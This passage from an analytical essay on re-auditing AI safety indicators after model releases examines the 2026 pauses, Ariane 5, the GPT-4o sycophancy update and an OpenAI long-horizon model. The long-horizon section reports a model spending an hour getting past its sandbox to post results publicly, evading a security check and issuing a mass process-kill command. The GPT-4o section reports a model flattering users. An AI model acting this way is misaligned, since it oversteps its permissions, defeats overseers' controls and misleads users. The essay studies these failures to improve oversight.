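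More people could finish the work sooner. Two or three people working full-time could do the four person-months of part-time work on DeepMind's case between two average releases, and four or five could do it in the shortest gap, 28 days. That seems feasible for a large developer. But it would cover only one round of comments, and the reviewers don't know how many rounds a decision would need or whether a faster review would be as good.

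A count of main releases also leaves out many changes. Suppliers may update a model without announcing it, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case note that frontier models change continuously between major releases. Customers fine-tune models and rewrite scaffolds on their own schedules, and no public register lists these changes. If the payment company adopted every main release and changed its scaffold every two weeks, it would have about 33 new configurations a year, nearly five times the number of main releases.

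Some changes don't involve software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, lists hardware, software, tools, calibration, human behaviour and the scope of the robot's tasks as things that can alter capability and risk. A company therefore needs other audit triggers besides releases.

The number of releases can also overstate the problem, because a customer may skip several releases or stay on an old version for months, and the release of a specialised model may not affect it. Each company should count the changes to its own configuration. A hospital that changes its system once a year could manage with an annual audit if it also re-audited after that change.

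### Tests at release

Developers test new models without waiting for an annual audit. OpenAI tests its models before staff use them outside isolation and again before release, publishes the results in a system card, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Kumari reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also test models before and after release, though much of the testing is internal. Developers may therefore reassess claims about a model with each release, even where the law requires much less.

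The public record doesn't show whether anyone re-audits the indicator set at the same time. A release test can establish that the claim "the agent rarely attempts unauthorised changes" was true in the test, but it doesn't restart the count of attempts in the field, set a new limit on task length, or add an indicator for an assumption introduced by the agent's memory. A developer may do all of this internally, but none of the system cards or policies described here includes the result.

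A developer's tests also can't cover a customer's safety argument. The payment company's argument depends on its own scaffold, tests and engineers, which OpenAI doesn't see when it releases a model. If the company keeps its old indicator data because the system card is good, it is relying on tests of a different configuration.

Two of the new outside assessments could come closer to an indicator audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the research organisation Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps in coverage. Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models subvert their developers' intentions. One is that the models have not attempted this during internal use, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Checking these two claims together makes sense because a record of no attempts is weak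 evidence if the monitors could not have detected them.

These assessments are the first phase, and their reports are not out yet. In September, OpenAI's chief executive pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz also argues that the access OpenAI is granting falls short of that. The assessments may show whether OpenAI's monitoring works on the models examined, but a single phase can't show whether the company rechecks its monitoring after each release.

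### Safeguards that several releases share

Many releases use the same safeguards, which might justify keeping much of an old audit. This argument is good for some safeguards, such as OpenAI's Control Room, which stops the output of research models within 35 seconds of a command. According to 日本時事新聞, it works through the infrastructure that runs the models, and the delay comes from stored permission checks. If a new model runs on the same infrastructure, there is little reason to discard the old timings. An auditor could treat those timings like the sandbox indicator in the coding example.

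OpenAI now uses restricted permissions, virtual machines and network boundaries to separate research models from the internet. It continually tests these barriers by having its most capable models try to break out. If one model fails to escape, that shows little about whether a more capable model could, even if the barriers stay the same. An indicator based on the number of successful escapes should therefore be restarted whenever a more capable model is tested.

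Monitors depend even more directly on the model they watch, as the findings about Astra's monitorability showed. A shared monitor can therefore weaken at once in every product that uses the new model. OpenAI has proposed making monitorability the main criterion at the first capability threshold, which suggests that it doesn't expect evidence about a monitor to carry over automatically. It has not published which safeguard indicators it keeps after a release and which it restarts.

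### The pauses of 2026

Several pauses in 2026 show that developers can delay work for safety despite competition. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also held back its largest planned run while it strengthened safeguards. A pause in September lasted 11 days. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

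These periods were long enough for a substantial re-audit. A four-person-month review, like that of DeepMind's safety case, would take about 11 days for 11 people working full-time, two weeks for nine, or six weeks for three. A company that can stop its most important training runs can also assign a few people to check its indicators.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they reviewed their whole set of safety indicators during the pauses. OpenAI used the September pause to investigate what had gone wrong and add blocks to two independent layers of its network controls. A safety argument would need claims about these new barriers and indicators that show whether they keep working. OpenAI has described the blocks and its monitoring of internet access, but there seems to be no public record of a full indicator review, either in September or during the other pauses.

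The pauses also applied to models in training, while customers continued to use the ones already released. The pauses gave engineers time to trace changes and repair definitions, but an unreleased model gains no field exposure. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber 35 days after the September pause ended. If a customer adopted it on the first day, every indicator that depended on the model's behaviour would have started from zero, however carefully OpenAI had used the 11 days of the pause.

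## Incidents in which a change left an assumption unchecked

Comparing audit schedules with release dates shows how easily an assumption can go out of date between two checks. The investigations of a rocket lost in 1996 and of two OpenAI models, in 2025 and 2026, give some idea of what happens when one does. In all three cases, the engineers had many tests, but none covered the assumption that their change had made false.

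### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its flight path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board that Lions chaired for the European and French space agencies.

The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of that software aligns the sensors before lift-off and is useless afterwards. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to alter software that worked.

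The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format that couldn't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the number exceeded the limit and the computer running the software shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup, which ran the same software, had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

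The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal velocity variable on Ariane 4, but if its value grows in proportion to the velocity, Ariane 5 needed at least five times the margin to be equally safe. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

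The supplier tested the inertial unit rigorously for environmental conditions such as those of a launch, but not on the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. Another facility simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. The original plan included the inertial units in these simulations, but in 1992 the project decided to use a software model instead, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. The board considered the reasons technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in relying on tests of the unit by itself or on its previous use on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

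Ariane 4's flight record, however long, was no evidence on this point because the number could not reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory. An indicator during the flight would not have helped either, because the rocket disintegrated about two seconds after the computers stopped. The only useful time to check the assumption was before launch.

The board recommended switching off the alignment software at lift-off, including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and simulating every mission with as much real equipment as possible. It also asked the project to identify every implicit assumption its flight software made about values from the equipment and check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use, which is close to a coverage audit. The board wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments as well as confirm that somebody had done the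 verification.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The release therefore relied on the assumption that combining individually harmless changes would be harmless.

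OpenAI had several kinds of checks in place:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
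| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the release process | None |

The A/B test added little independent evidence about this update because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them more, which also raises its score on the test.

OpenAI had to weigh these good results against the testers' unease. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a more specific warning. Three of the more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees they interviewed for *The New York Times* said that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that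 its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was developing tests for sycophancy and that Anthropic had had one since 2022. A coverage audit would have listed avoiding sycophancy as a requirement that needed an indicator but had none.

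The rollback also relied on an unchecked assumption. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version, which dated from late March, as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the versions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had in mind when he admitted the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A company that restores an old model can also reuse that model's indicator data, but those data don't cover behaviour that nobody measured.

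After the incident, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its successor 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

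These numbers would have been useful in April, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the new metric could have the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings. The card still gives no score at which OpenAI would stop a release.

### The long-horizon model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In use, it misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company disclosed the pause on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

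In one incident, the model had instructions to share its results on a public benchmark only within OpenAI, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent about an hour finding a way past its sandbox restrictions, then posted the results publicly. In another incident, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that stopped it.

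Earlier models had usually given up and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, so their record could make the sandbox seem stronger than it was. Many of the controls also checked one action at a time, on the assumption that a series of acceptable actions will have an acceptable outcome. A model that works for days takes far more actions and has more chances to combine them into something nobody would have approved.

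Longer tasks therefore change what an indicator has to measure. If testers run 1,000 ten-minute tests, they get about 167 hours of exposure but could never see a model escape after an hour of trying. Twenty 8-hour tests would give slightly less exposure and could reveal the problem. Exposure for such an indicator should therefore be reported as both the length of each run and the total. The metric also has to change, because a sequence of actions could break a rule as a whole while the count of forbidden actions stayed at zero.

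OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them better.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. It published no counts and noted that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. The severity ratings may also be too low. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

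A replay also tests the safeguards on failures the company already knows about. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), praises OpenAI for the pause and its candour, but warns that repeatedly patching the latest problem could leave the underlying misalignment in place. Even a good evaluation built from an incident can become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a test environment realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

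OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July post. It did not report how many hours or sessions this covered. It has continued to adjust the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each adjustment changes the configuration, so the replay results may not apply to the monitor now running.

### Whether tracing would have found the assumptions

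| | Ariane 5 | GPT-4o | Long-horizon model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change | Old software on a new trajectory | Several training changes at once | Much longer autonomous work |
| Assumption that failed | The velocity number stays within its limit | The changes are harmless in combination | Models stop when blocked, and acceptable actions add up to an acceptable result |
| Written down? | Agreed, but hard to find | Not in OpenAI's account, though the ban on sycophancy was | Not in OpenAI's account |
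| Would tracing have flagged it? | Probably not | It would have flagged the claim about sycophancy | Only in part |
| Warning before the failure | None reported | Testers' unease | None reported |
| What revealed the problem | The loss of the rocket | Users' complaints and early monitoring | Monitored internal use |

Tracing would probably have failed on Ariane 5 because the link to the trajectory was missing. The alignment software had not changed, so an algorithm such as GSN-IA would have marked the claims about it "reuse" unless somebody had linked them to the trajectory. A manifest of the inputs to the engineers' analysis would also have omitted the trajectory, since they don't seem to have used any trajectory data. If a safety argument had included "Ariane 4 trajectory" as context for the claim about the safety margin, the claim would have been marked as challenged under Kelly and McDermid's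 rules as soon as the trajectory changed. The board found that the source code contained no justification for the decision, and concluded that the amount of documentation had obscured the assumption from outside reviewers. An assumption can therefore be recorded somewhere and still not be found by any tracing method.

Tracing the change would have been easier for GPT-4o. The update involved retraining, so a sound method would have marked every claim about the model's behaviour "recheck", including a claim that it isn't sycophantic. An engineer rechecking that claim would have found that the release process had no test for sycophancy. This assumes OpenAI had a safety argument to trace, which is doubtful because the company was still working towards safety cases in September 2026.

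The same rule would have flagged claims about the long-horizon model's behaviour. But OpenAI's evaluations for deploying a new model did not catch these failures, and a "recheck" mark is of little use if engineers repeat a test designed for shorter tasks. Claims about the sandbox would have been at particular risk of going unchecked, because an engineer could easily link them only to the sandbox's code and mark them "reuse" when the model was replaced with a more persistent one.

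### Missing indicators and overruled warnings

The GPT-4o case involved two failures that need different remedies. OpenAI's release process had no measure of sycophancy, and OpenAI could fix that by adding one. OpenAI also released the update despite a warning from its testers. More indicators would not necessarily have prevented the release, because the decision-makers could have overruled those too.

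The testers' unease was not strictly an indicator, because it had no threshold or stated amount of observation. This probably made it easier to overrule, since nobody had decided beforehand how many worried testers should delay a release. A company could, for example, decide before testing begins that if 3 of 20 testers independently report the same problem, the release must wait until someone has measured it. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but the A/B results could not influence them.

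There is no sign of an overruled warning in the other two cases. On Ariane 5, reviewers did not realise what could happen if the alignment software ran during flight. OpenAI mentions no warning before it gave staff access to the long-horizon model, but it acted once the misbehaviour appeared in monitored use. This suggests that limited deployment can partly make up for a missing indicator if the first failures are small enough to survive, which was not the case on Ariane 5's maiden flight.

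### What three incidents can establish

These reports show how changes have made unchecked assumptions false. The evidence about the cause is strongest for Ariane 5, because investigators recovered both inertial units, read their memory and reproduced the failure. OpenAI was more tentative about the GPT-4o update. It wrote that each change "may have played a part", and published no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time.

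The reports can't establish how often this happens, because all three cases are known only because something went wrong, and updates that passed safely rarely get a report. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of updates and a consistent test on every one. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, but that count doesn't establish a failure rate of about one in five. Altman's remark implies that at least two updates were too sycophantic, and without a measurement nobody can say how the others would have scored.

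Monitoring can supply such a count. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of coding sessions, many of them from deliberate tests. OpenAI's July post gives no comparable total for the long-horizon model.

Who wrote the reports also matters. The space agencies responsible for Ariane 5 appointed the inquiry board, but its members came from outside the project and could examine the wreckage, code and documents. OpenAI investigated its own models and decided what to publish. Its accounts are unusually frank about its mistakes, but journalists and a post by Altman, not the post-mortems, revealed the Slack channel and the sycophancy of the restored version. For the long-horizon model, no similar outside investigation exists to compare with OpenAI's account.
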